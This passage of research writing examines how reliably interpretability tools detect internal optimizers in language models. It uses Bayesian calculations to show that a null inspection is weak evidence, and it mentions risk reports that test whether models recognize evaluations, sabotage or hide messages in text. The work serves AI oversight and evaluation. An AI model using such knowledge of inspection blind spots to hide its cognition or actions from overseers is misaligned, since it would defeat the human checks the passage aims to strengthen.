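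In the rabbit couplet, the interventions showed that a word represented at the newline affected the words that followed. This is a narrower finding than the word "planning" suggests, which is that the model considered where its text was going. Jacopin's experiments with small open models show how easily the label could be applied too broadly, since the position that mattered there was usually the last token of the prompt, where there was nothing left to plan.

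Researchers who report an internal optimizer should state what their intervention changed and what the simplest explanation would predict. If amplifying a feature thought to represent an option's score makes the model choose that option, the feature might only promote the option's words. The finding would be much stronger if the same feature made the model more likely to choose whichever option the researchers attached it to, and if it had no effect when the model had only one option.

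### What finding nothing is worth

Suppose someone inspects a model and finds no internal optimizer. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely the inspection was to find one. If p is the probability they gave to an optimizer beforehand and d is the chance of detecting one that exists, then, with no false alarms, the probability afterwards is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 20% and d is 25%. Out of 100 such models, 20 would contain an optimizer, and the inspection would find it in 5 of them. It would find nothing in the other 95, of which 15 contain one. An inspection that finds nothing therefore lowers the probability that a model contains an optimizer from 20% to 15 in 95, or about 16%.

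| Chance of detecting an optimizer that exists | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% |

Nobody has measured how likely these tools are to detect an optimizer. Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on 25% of prompts, but many of those prompts involved short computations with familiar concepts. For the reasons above, the chance of recognizing a search could well be lower than 25%.

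Repeating an inspection with the same tool probably helps less than running independent inspections would, since a tool that ignores attention will miss a comparison made in attention every time. If ten inspections each had an independent 25% chance of finding an optimizer that was there, and all found nothing, the probability that the model contains one would fall to about 1%. Suppose instead that half of all possible optimizers are invisible to the tool and that each inspection has a 50% chance of finding one of the others. The first inspection still has a 25% chance overall, but after ten clean inspections the probability would be about 11%, and further inspections with the same tool would hardly lower it. Using a different kind of tool would be more informative.

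False alarms make a positive result weaker evidence of an optimizer. If the inspection also gave positive results for 10% of the models without an optimizer, then out of 100 models it would give 5 correct positives and 8 false ones. A positive result would raise the probability that a model has an optimizer from 20% to only 38%.

Lindsey and colleagues treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses, because the graphs can't support certainty about the original model. A graph with no sign of an optimizer therefore can't show for certain that the model doesn't have one. Anthropic doesn't rely on interpretability alone in its risk reports. One report includes both an exploratory interpretability investigation and tests of whether the model recognizes evaluations, can carry out sabotage or can hide messages in its text.

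Researchers could replace the invented 25% with a measurement. They could train language models to perform a known search within the forward pass, mix them with models that give the same answers from memory, and ask people to identify which models search. This would give a first estimate of the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, though the results would depend on how closely the planted searches resembled one that ordinary training might produce.
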